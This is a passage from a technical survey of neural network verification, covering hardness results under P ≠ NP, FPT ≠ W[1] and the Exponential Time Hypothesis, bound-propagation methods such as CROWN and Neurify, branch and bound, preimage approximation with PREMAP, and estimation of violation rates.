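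The simple reduction isn't strong enough to prove this. If the best assignment leaves one clause unsatisfied, the maximum is only 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula, however long the formula is, but the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of parameters, which is about 14m. The proof therefore uses Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The maximum is m/3 for the first kind and at most 3m/10 for the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. By Soltanalian's bounds, the noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average. The probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

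His simulations show why the margin has to grow with the network. He built networks from identical blocks and measured how much noise made the guarantee fail half the time. That noise level stayed near 0.0011 for anything from 1 to 128 blocks when every block contained an unsatisfied clause, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 over the same range when only one block did.

The theorem covers networks that an adversary has designed to be hard. As Soltanalian points out, it doesn't predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on real data. It shows that the absence of exact coincidences is not enough to make verification fast. If trained networks are easier to verify, some other property must be the reason.

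### Few inputs, one hidden layer

The reduction from 3-SAT uses more inputs as the formula grows, so it leaves open whether verification is easy for networks with few inputs, such as those in control systems. If the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are fixed, verification takes polynomial time in principle, because a program can list the network's linear regions and solve a linear program in each. There are at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. But this bound grows exponentially with d. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, n^d is 10⁴ for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten.

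Parameterised complexity studies whether an algorithm can keep such a quantity out of the exponent. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time F(k)·Sᶜ, where S is the size of the input. F may grow very fast, but the exponent c must not depend on k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two graph problems:

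- Vertex Cover asks whether some k nodes touch every edge. For any edge not yet touched, one of its two ends must be among the k nodes, so a program can try both. It makes at most k such choices, which gives about 2ᵏ cases. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable.
- Clique asks whether some k nodes are all joined to one another. The obvious method tries every set of k nodes, and no known method removes k from the exponent.

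With 1,000 nodes and k = 10, the first method considers about 1,000 cases and the second about 2.6 × 10²³ sets.

The class W[1] contains the problems that translate efficiently into Clique, with a clique size k that depends only on the original parameter. A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique translates into it in the same way, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for Clique. The assumption that Clique has no such algorithm, written FPT ≠ W[1], plays the same role as P ≠ NP does for polynomial time. Above W[1] are the classes W[2], W[3] and so on, each containing the one before and probably larger.

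In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network can output a positive value is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. For one hidden layer (ℓ = 2), they reduce a version of Clique to this problem. In this version, every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node of that colour.

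1. Give each node a whole number such that all sums of two of these numbers are different, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13.
2. For each colour, build a function of that colour's input that is zero except for narrow spikes of height 1 at the numbers of its nodes.
3. For each pair of colours, build a function of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike of height 1 wherever the sum belongs to two joined nodes.
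4. Add all these functions together and subtract one less than their number.

A spike takes three neurons. For instance, ReLU(8t + 1) − 2·ReLU(8t) + ReLU(8t − 1) is 1 at t = 0 and 0 whenever |t| ≥ 1/8.

Suppose node A has the first colour and number 1, nodes B and C have the second colour and numbers 2 and 4, and the only edge joins A to C. There are three functions, one for each colour and one for the pair of colours, so step 4 subtracts 2. At (1, 4), both inputs select a node and the inputs add up to 5, the sum for the edge, so all three functions equal 1 and the output is 1. At (1, 2), the sum is 3, which matches no edge, so the output is 0. In general, the output can be positive only if every function is positive, which requires an edge between every pair of selected nodes. The spikes are narrow enough that this also holds for inputs slightly off a whole number.

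The number of inputs, d, equals the size of the clique, however large the graph is. An algorithm for such networks that kept d out of the exponent of its running time would therefore also solve Clique without the clique size in the exponent. The reduction uses small weights, and only a constant number of them per neuron, so restricting the network to small, sparse weights wouldn't make the problem easier.

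With more hidden layers, the network can encode a formula with several alternating levels of "and" and "or". The first hidden layer determines which variables the inputs select, and the later layers evaluate the levels in turn. This is why each added layer raises the hardness by one class.

### One input, many layers

Froese and colleagues prove that, if depth is unlimited, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even when the network has only one input. Their construction encodes k choices as the digits of one number. In base 1,000, for example, the number 407,012,980 encodes the choices 407, 12 and 980. One hidden layer extracts the leading digit by summing step-like functions, and each later layer subtracts the previous digit and extracts the next. After k layers, the network has recovered all the choices and can evaluate a formula on them.

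The zigzag construction in the previous section showed that a deep network with one input can have exponentially many boundary points. This didn't prove that verification is hard, because an algorithm might exploit the zigzag's regular pattern. The digit construction shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can verify every deep network, unless P = NP.

Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum over a box to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard, because the estimate would reveal whether the maximum is positive. So unless P = NP, a sound method that always finishes in polynomial time must give very loose bounds on some networks.

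Some closely related problems are easier. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere takes polynomial time, but the same problem is hard for two hidden layers. We can therefore quickly check whether two networks with one hidden layer have the same output on every input, because their difference is also a network with one hidden layer and we can test whether it is zero everywhere. Checking whether they assign the same class to every input is NP-hard, even when one of them classifies every input as negative, because we must then decide whether the other classifies any input as positive.

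### Counting, and weights that are not known exactly

Counting solutions is usually harder than deciding whether one exists. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting the linear regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number is hard. For some common definitions of a region, counting needs only polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

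The formula in the previous section gives the exact count for one hidden layer if the hyperplanes have no special alignment, so the hard cases must be networks whose hyperplanes are specially aligned. Counting the boundary pieces inside a box is also NP-hard, because in Soltanalian's reduction the cube contains no pieces exactly when the Boolean formula is unsatisfiable.

All these results treat the weights as known numbers. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) considers weights that may lie anywhere in a given range, as they might after radiation damage, an attack on the memory, or storage on imprecise analogue hardware. The problem is then to decide whether some permitted combination of weights and input produces an unsafe output. Linear arithmetic is not enough for this, because the formula multiplies unknown weights by unknown values.

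Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class of problems, called ∃ℝ, contains NP and is probably larger. The problem is this hard even without ReLUs, when every neuron simply passes on its input and ordinary verification takes polynomial time. It is also this hard when the ranges are very narrow. In Soltanalian's setting, by contrast, the verifier is given the weights after the noise has been applied, so the problem stays within linear arithmetic.

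Wurm also studies backdoors, which are trigger patterns that someone has trained a network to respond to. Detecting one requires checking whether *some* trigger works on *all* inputs. If the trigger is made of symbols from a finite set, a polynomial number of ordinary robustness queries can't answer this question unless a standard conjecture about complexity classes is false.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

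NP-hardness doesn't prove that exact analysis takes exponential time. Even if P ≠ NP, there could be a verifier that takes 2^√N steps for a network with N neurons, which is far fewer than 2ᴺ. Similarly, W[1]-hardness rules out an exponent on N that stays constant as the number of inputs d grows, but not an exponent of √d. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons and 16 inputs, an exponent of √d would mean 100⁴ = 10⁸ steps instead of 100¹⁶ = 10³².

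For a quarter of a century, researchers closed such gaps with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with v variables needs at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case. If this is true, the exponent for Clique must grow in proportion to k. Froese and colleagues used their reduction to conclude that the exponent for verification must likewise grow in proportion to d if the depth is fixed. In September 2026 they therefore described enumerating all the regions, which takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, as essentially optimal.

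The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that solves 3-SAT in roughly 2^(C·v·log log v/√(log v)) steps for some constant C. The exponent shrinks as a fraction of v as v grows, so no constant c can satisfy the hypothesis. The accompanying computer-checked proof establishes a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. One of Anthropic's Claude models found the core of this refutation on 16 October without human input.

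| Result about exact verification | Assumption behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | stands |
| None that is fast on average after small noise | NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms | stands |
| For fixed depth, d cannot leave the exponent | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands |
| For fixed depth, the exponent must grow in proportion to d | Exponential Time Hypothesis | no longer has support |

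The last result may still be true. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false, as Lance Fortnow notes in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The refutation also doesn't supply a faster algorithm than the one that enumerates all the regions. FPT ≠ W[1] has lost some support, because it used to follow from the hypothesis and is now a separate assumption, but nothing has refuted it.

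The new algorithms speed up another problem only if it translates into 3-SAT without many more variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of graph problems whose natural translation turns n nodes into about n·log n variables, and even that extra logarithmic factor cancels the speedup. Verification queries seem much less likely to benefit, because writing one as a purely Boolean formula requires encoding the arithmetic on the weights bit by bit, which takes far more variables than the network has neurons.

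### Replacement hypotheses

Several groups have proposed replacements for the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that solve satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the formula and ε is any fixed positive number. An exponent of L^0.99 would violate the hypothesis, but the new algorithms are consistent with it because they reduce the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of L.

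Brunner and colleagues prove a general theorem for carrying this hypothesis over to other problems. They don't discuss neural networks, but the theorem applies to Soltanalian's reduction, which turns m clauses into 4m neurons. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no exact verifier can handle every network with N neurons in 2^(N^0.99) steps. This bound is an inference from the two papers. It would make the worst-case running time nearly exponential in the number of neurons, which is almost what the old hypothesis implied.

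The Satisfiability Hypothesis can't recover the lost bound on the exponent in d, because it doesn't separate running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor. For that purpose, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis. The task is to find a clique with one node from each row in a graph whose nodes form k rows of k. Trying every choice takes kᵏ = 2^(k·log k) steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k·log k. As Molter explains, Szeider proved that if this holds, the exponent for ordinary Clique must grow in proportion to k. The reduction by Froese and colleagues doesn't depend on where the bound for Clique comes from, so one can infer that the k × k Clique Hypothesis would also restore the bound for networks of fixed depth. Enumeration would then again be essentially optimal in its dependence on d.

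So far the k × k Clique Hypothesis has survived. Direct translations of the problem into 3-SAT have too many variables or clauses that are too long for the new algorithms to help. A faster method for ordinary Clique, also from 2026, improves only the constant in the exponent, according to Brunner and colleagues. But the hypothesis is only weeks old and could still be disproved. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts how several long-standing conjectures of this kind were disproved within a few weeks in October 2026. One of them was that the standard quadratic-time method is essentially the best possible for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Brunner and colleagues list weaker assumptions to fall back on if theirs fails too.

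### Why solvers have not become faster

SMT solvers have a SAT solver at their core, but the 3-SAT algorithm examined in Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* would not make verification faster. Szeider worked out from the algorithm's own settings how large a formula must be before the algorithm stops trying every assignment. The main version needs at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. In the appendix version, the one that achieves the stated bound, the variables and clauses must number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹, which has more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store a formula of either size, so both versions are exhaustive searches on any input that fits into memory. Ordinary SAT solvers, which learn from conflicts and skip large parts of the search, are far better in practice.

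The formula for the running time supports the same conclusion. With logarithms to base 2, log log v/√(log v) is about 0.97 for a million variables, so even if the constant C were 1, the exponent would fall by only 3 per cent.

### Which restrictions would help?

The hardness results apply to whole classes of networks, so a restriction to easier networks could still avoid them. Froese and colleagues see no obvious candidate for such a restriction. It would need to keep the number of linear regions small, and they consider it unclear which assumptions would be natural or whether trained networks satisfy them.

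Some questions are easier to answer for input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are non-negative. These weights make the output a convex function of the input. A single linear program can find the minimum of such a function over a box, so it is easy to prove that the score stays above zero. Proving that the score stays below zero is harder because it depends on the maximum, which is NP-hard to find even for input-convex networks, since the Max-Cut networks are input-convex.

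A more general approach limits the exponential cost to the unstable neurons, which are those that computed bounds do not fix as active or inactive. If there are u of them, a program can try all 2ᵘ patterns of their states and solve one linear program for each. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in u, for any number of inputs, layers and neurons. If only 20 of a network's thousands of neurons are unstable for a given query, the program solves at most about a million linear programs.

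## How can the boundary be enclosed when exact analysis costs too much?

A program can compute lower and upper limits on the score f without locating the boundary exactly. If the upper limit is below zero throughout a box, or the lower limit is above zero throughout it, the boundary does not enter the box. This is as much a proof as an "unsatisfiable" answer from an exact solver, and it often takes little more computation than running the network a few times. But if the limits are too loose, zero can lie between them even when the boundary is outside the box, and the test is then inconclusive.

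### From intervals to linear bounds

The simplest limits come from interval arithmetic, which calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron, one layer at a time. On the unit square, where z1 and z2 range from −1 to 1, this gives the limit f ≤ 3/2 found earlier, although the true maximum is 1/2. The limit is too high because the calculation doesn't use the fact that z2 = −z1, so it includes the impossible case where both neurons output 1.

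Symbolic bounds keep that record by expressing each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs. This is easy for a neuron whose state is fixed, but an unstable neuron has no single linear formula, and earlier symbolic methods fell back on an interval there. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the neuron between two parallel lines instead. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

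u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Both lines stay within −l·u/(u − l) of the true value. In the worked example, h1 lies between (x1 − x2)/2 and (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and h2 lies between the same expressions with x1 and x2 swapped. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs, and f lies between −1/2 and 1/2, its exact range.

Neurify, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, computed output ranges about half as wide as those from interval arithmetic. On MNIST classifiers, the average width fell from 112 to 52 with 48 hidden neurons, from 230 to 102 with 100, and from 1,271 to 624 with 1,024.

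CROWN, a method from the same year, computes linear bounds backwards from the output. α,β-CROWN and several other tools build on it. CROWN finds an upper bound as follows.

1. Write the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs h.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's h by its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Each z is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute that function and repeat until only the inputs remain.
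4. The result has the form a·x + c. Over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, its largest value is a·x̂ + Σ|aⱼ|εⱼ + c.

Step 2 needs l and u for every unstable neuron. The program obtains them by first applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. CROWN uses the same upper line as Neurify, but its lower line is α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

A year earlier, Ehlers had used a tighter enclosure, the triangle relaxation, which keeps two lower lines at once:

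h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Finding the best bound now takes a linear program instead of simple substitution. In the worked example, h1 + h2 is at most (z1 + 1)/2 + (z2 + 1)/2 = 1, so f is again at most 1/2. With its tightest constants, the mixed-integer encoding gave the same value, because it reduces to the triangle when its 0-or-1 variables can be fractions.

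### What single-neuron relaxations miss

These methods can be less precise than the worked example suggests. Suppose two identical neurons have the same input t, between −1 and 1, and output weights of 1 and −1. The network's output is ReLU(t) − ReLU(t), which is always zero. But at t = 0, the triangle allows the first neuron to output 1/2 and the second to output 0, so the relaxed output can reach 1/2. CROWN's upper bound is (t + 1)/2 − αt, which is always 1/2 if α = 1/2 but reaches 1 if α is 0 or 1.

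The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron for given l and u. Its three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle. The error comes from relaxing the neurons separately, and it adds up across neurons. For example, a network made of k pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel always outputs zero, but its relaxed output can reach k/2.

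The relaxation gets looser with depth, because loose bounds in one layer widen the triangles in the next. A verifier can tighten it by narrowing l and u, splitting neurons, or adding constraints that link neurons, such as h1 = h2 here. By the hardness results above, none of these methods can be both fast and sufficient for every network unless P = NP.

### Branch and bound

Suppose a relaxation gives linear functions L and U with L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x). The class is certainly positive where L is above zero and certainly negative where U is below zero. The rest is an undecided band that contains the boundary. In the worked example, setting α to 1 for neuron 1 and to 0 for neuron 2 gives L = x1 − x2 − 1/2, while U is 1/2 everywhere. No point is certainly negative, and L is positive only on one corner triangle, so seven eighths of the square remains undecided.

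Branch and bound divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part. One can split on a neuron or on an input:

- Splitting on neuron 1 divides the square along its diagonal. On the side where x1 ≥ x2, neuron 2 must be inactive, so f is exactly x1 − x2 − 1/2. The other side is similar, and the undecided band shrinks to the boundary itself.
- Halving both inputs gives four smaller squares. In the lower right and upper left squares, both neurons have fixed states and the bounds are exact. In the other two, the triangle relaxation gives f ≤ 0.

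Splitting the inputs soon becomes infeasible as their number grows. Halving each of d inputs once produces 2ᵈ boxes, or about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Verifiers therefore usually split inputs for controllers with few inputs and split neurons for image classifiers.

Neurify splits neurons, but it first uses a linear solver to check whether the relaxed constraints allow a violation. If they don't, the property is proved. If they do, Neurify runs the network on the solver's solution to check whether it is a real counterexample or only a product of the relaxation. If it isn't real, Neurify picks the unstable neuron with the largest estimated influence on the output, splits on it, and solves a linear program for each half. Neurify took about nine minutes on the ACAS Xu property on which Reluplex had timed out, which requires that the advice never be a strong turn when vertical separation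 is large.

Wang and colleagues also measured what splitting adds to the relaxation. They tested a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 neurons on 100 images, allowing every pixel to change by up to ε.

| ε | Undecided with the relaxation alone | Undecided with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

The number of undecided images falls again for large ε because counterexamples become common enough to find. The hardest boxes to decide are those that barely reach or barely miss the boundary.

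Splitting on neurons is complete, as in Reluplex, provided the program enforces the assumed states exactly. Splitting on inputs gives a weaker guarantee. The bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink, so the method eventually settles any query where f stays strictly on one side of zero or crosses to the other. If f reaches zero without crossing it, the method may keep halving boxes forever.

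### Optimised bounds, cuts and clipping

A verifier may have to bound millions of subproblems, so small improvements to each bound matter. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent, which would find the value 1/2 in the example of the cancelling neurons. β-CROWN also uses the split. In a branch that assumes z ≤ 0, the product β·z is never positive for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound on f keeps the bound valid. The program then chooses β to make the final bound as tight as possible. Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that involve several neurons, like h1 = h2 above.

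These techniques mostly improve the bound on the output. Hidden neurons vastly outnumber outputs, so tools typically compute l and u for them once, at the start, and reuse the same values in every branch. The reused bounds can be too loose. In the worked example, if the program still uses −1 and 1 as the bounds for z2 in the half where x1 ≥ x2, then U is (x1 − x2)/2, which is never negative there, so the program can't certify any point of the negative class.

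*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the bounds on hidden neurons with little extra work by reusing linear constraints that the verifier has already computed.

*Complete clipping* recomputes the bound of one neuron under such a constraint. To bound z2 = x2 − x1 subject to x2 − x1 ≤ 0, it subtracts β times the constraint's left-hand side, which leaves (1 − β)(x2 − x1). The maximum of this expression over the square is |1 − β|, which is zero when β = 1. Therefore z2 ≤ 0, and neuron 2 is inactive. For a single constraint, the program finds the best β exactly by sorting at most d candidate values. With several constraints, it adjusts one β at a time.

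*Relaxed clipping* shrinks the input box to the smallest box containing all the points that satisfy the constraint, then recomputes every neuron's bounds over it. It cannot shrink the box here, because the triangle x1 ≥ x2 touches all four sides of the square. But if only points with x1 − x2 ≥ 1/2 remained to be checked, clipping would cut the square to a quarter of its area.

On one network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds after relaxed clipping. The table shows the effect on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting inputs.

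| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million subproblems, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Networks in computer systems | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so the numbers of subproblems are a fairer comparison. Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, but on the last benchmark the extra work on each one took more time than it saved. Complete clipping helped most on the hardest problems. It took 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems to prove that a drone controller is stable over an especially large region of states. Neither plain α,β-CROWN nor relaxed clipping finished that proof within three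 days.

Clipping and cutting planes complement each other on image classifiers, which call for splitting on neurons. The next table shows how many robustness problems β-CROWN proves alone, with cutting planes from the BICCOS tool, with clipping, and with both.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
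| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped more on the first benchmark, and clipping helped more on the other two, which use much larger networks.

### Enclosing the region of a class

The same linear bounds can describe a whole class region. Every input with L(x) ≥ 0 belongs to the positive class or lies on the boundary, so these inputs form an inner approximation of the class's preimage. Every input in the positive class has U(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs that satisfy this inequality form an outer approximation. With several classes, each comparison between two scores gives one inequality, and together the inequalities define a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. PREMAP, by Zhang and colleagues, splits the input region into parts by branch and bound and takes the union of their polytopes.

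The slopes that work best for a preimage can be the worst for an ordinary query. In the worked example, the lower bound is

L = (α1 − α2)(x1 − x2) − 1/2.

Setting α1 = α2 raises the lowest value of L over the square to −1/2, but L is then −1/2 everywhere, so the inner approximation is empty. With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the lowest value falls to −3/2, but the inner approximation is one of the two corner triangles, which is half of the positive class. PREMAP therefore chooses the slopes to maximise the estimated volume of the inner approximation or minimise that of the outer one. After one split on neuron 1, it could recover both triangles exactly.

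INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, was designed for outer approximations. It repeatedly uses the condition on the output to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds. This can give closer approximations, but its computation grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas PREMAP's grows linearly. Zhang and colleagues compared both with an exact method. In the table, coverage is the approximation's volume as a percentage of the true preimage's volume, so the ideal is 100 per cent for both inner and outer approximations.

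| Task and network | Method | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 2 inputs, two layers of 10 | exact | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | the same |
| | INVPROP | 91%, 2.4 s | 106%, 0.8 s |
| | PREMAP | 4 polytopes, 95%, 1.1 s | 4 polytopes, 108%, 1.1 s |
| CartPole, two layers of 64 | INVPROP | 81 polytopes, 76%, 20 s | 196 polytopes, 112%, 225 s |
| | PREMAP | 25 polytopes, 77%, 13 s | 8 polytopes, 124%, 6 s |
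| Aircraft formation, two layers of 256 | INVPROP | 295 polytopes, 44%, 361 s | 205 polytopes, 188%, 361 s |
| | PREMAP | 20 polytopes, 77%, 13 s | 13 polytopes, 123%, 9 s |

The exact method couldn't handle the two larger networks. For those, PREMAP stopped once its inner approximation reached 75 per cent or its outer one reached 125 per cent, so the approximations could have been closer with more time.

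For images, PREMAP splits on neurons. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could vary by up to 0.07, PREMAP needed 40 polytopes and 29 seconds to cover three quarters of the inputs that keep the correct class. With a limit of 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and 366 seconds. Without the β terms described above, it had covered only 17 per cent at 0.09 after more than eight minutes. Patches, in which a few pixels can take any value, were harder, and PREMAP covered only 43 per cent for a 4 × 4 patch in the centre of the image.

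The polytopes provably lie inside the preimage or contain it, but their coverage is estimated from random samples. On an MNIST query at 0.04, α,β-CROWN was still undecided after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100 per cent coverage in 3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that the coverage figure holds only up to sampling error. In 784 dimensions, a region of adversarial examples can be far too small for any sample to hit, so PREMAP did not resolve the query either.

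*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP that can handle convolutional networks. PREMAP split on the neuron that divided the sample points most evenly, whereas PREMAP2 favours neurons whose relaxation contributes most to the output error. This change brought the largest gain in the paper's tests. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a part of the input region has too few, and fixes several neurons at once when each has the same state across all samples.

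The tests of inner approximations used traffic sign images of 32 × 32 pixels with patches between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6, so at most 36 of the 1,024 pixels varied. The table gives the share of cases that reached 90 per cent coverage within ten minutes. ProbSpec is a rival method that splits only on inputs.

| Network | ProbSpec | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers of 300 | 29% | 50% | 85% |
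| Convolutional | 13% | 36% | 70% |

Many of these cases need no splitting. PREMAP2 finished 79 per cent of the harder ones on the fully connected network and 68 per cent on the convolutional one, while ProbSpec finished about 5 per cent or less on each. The convolutional network has fewer weights but is slower to analyse, because its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons.

Splitting on inputs sometimes works better than splitting on neurons. On the aircraft formation task, the original PREMAP split on inputs and reached 75 per cent coverage in about three minutes. For the same input region, PREMAP2 split on neurons and had reached 47 per cent at its ten-minute limit.

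Using both an inner and an outer approximation leaves fewer points uncertain. For example, Kotha and colleagues trained a two-input network to separate normal data from outliers. INVPROP's outer approximation of the normal region could certify some points as outliers. PREMAP2 added an inner approximation that certifies other points as normal, so only the points between the two approximations remain uncertain. On a CPU, PREMAP2 computed the inner approximation in 7 seconds and its own outer approximation in 3 seconds. INVPROP took 12 seconds on a GPU to compute a slightly looser outer approximation.

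### Measuring the share of each class

Sometimes it is useful to know what proportion of inputs lies on one side of the boundary. For instance, if a controller gives bad advice for some inputs, its developers will want to know how often. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in a given set that violate a property, treating the inputs as points on a fine grid so that the set is finite. Computing this rate exactly is #P-hard, as is counting linear regions.

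Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and whether it contains a point without one. If the box contains only one kind of point, it needs no further splitting. Otherwise, the method halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. Boxes fit a slanted boundary poorly. In the worked example, after ten halvings of each input, the boundary still cuts through 1,024 boxes, although a single inequality would describe each corner of the positive class inside the square. With five inputs, the number of such boxes can grow by a factor of 16 each time all the sides are halved. On networks with two layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took more than three hours with two inputs and failed to finish in 24 hours with five.

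CountingProVe is their approximate alternative. It computes a lower limit on the violation rate as follows.

1. Try to count exactly, but give up after a fraction of a second.
2. If that fails, find some violations by sampling and cut the box at their median along one input.
3. Keep one half, chosen at random, and return to step 1.
4. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations in the final box by 2ˢ to estimate the total, and divide by 2^β to be cautious.
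5. Repeat everything t times and take the smallest estimate.

Each violation survives s random choices with probability 1/2ˢ, so the estimate is right on average before the cautious division. By Markov's inequality, a single estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β), and all t estimates are too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). This guarantee holds even if the cuts divide the violations poorly. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so each limit is wrong with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. They report at least 99 per cent confidence for the whole interval, but either limit could fail, so the guarantee for both together is about 98.4 per cent.

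For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took four hours to show that between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of a set of inputs violate a property about distant, slow intruders. For a network with ten input variables, it took five hours to obtain an interval three percentage points wide.

Random sampling would usually estimate the violation rate with less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100,000 uniformly random inputs give the rate to within about half a percentage point with 99 per cent confidence, however many input variables or neurons the network has. Networks this small could process that many inputs in seconds. Symbolic methods are more useful for locating the violations, because they return regions rather than just a rate. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses ε-ProVe to list safe regions of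 the input space. The guarantee is probabilistic because ε-ProVe predicts the range of outputs in each region statistically.

PREMAP can also check whether at least a given share of inputs satisfies a property, by comparing the volume of its inner approximation with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete when it splits on neurons, and sound when it splits on inputs. But PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling, so a result close to the threshold may be wrong. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals for the volumes. With 2,000 samples per region, nine out of ten intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

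Estimates are less precise when some inputs are much more likely than others. In a fairness test, Björklund and colleagues measured how often a small network predicts a high income for women and for men, using a statistical model of the population. ProbSpec bounded the share for women between 56.4 and 57.4 per cent. PREMAP2 split on both of the network's neurons, which made its regions exact, so all of its error came from sampling. Its estimate was 58.4 per cent and varied by 2.6 percentage points between runs.

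### Fixing neurons to find a crossing

Relaxations allow more behaviour than the network has, but an analysis can also allow less by considering only inputs that put chosen neurons in fixed states. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (Docena, Wahl and colleagues, 2021) fixes a neuron as active by replacing ReLU(z) with z and requiring z ≥ 0, or as inactive by replacing it with 0 and requiring z < 0. Each fixed neuron removes one "or" from the formula. Any solution is also valid for the original network, so there are no spurious counterexamples to check.

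If we fix neuron 1 as active and neuron 2 as inactive in the worked example, a single linear program finds the boundary point (1/2, 0). If we fix both as active, there is no solution, although the boundary crosses the square twice. An "unsatisfiable" answer therefore rules out boundary points only among inputs that produce the chosen states. The method of Bastani and colleagues was the extreme case because it fixed every neuron, searching only where none changes state.

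Docena and colleagues choose the states by running the network on its training data. They fix every neuron in its more frequent state and, if the solver finds no input, release one neuron at a time, starting with those whose states were most evenly divided. They were looking for inputs that reveal whether someone has tampered with a network's weights, but the technique works for any query whose answer is an input. On six classifiers of small traffic-sign images, with 60 to 180 hidden neurons, Z3 solved two queries without fixing neurons and five with fixing, the latter in 36 to 264 seconds each. It failed on the largest network both ways.

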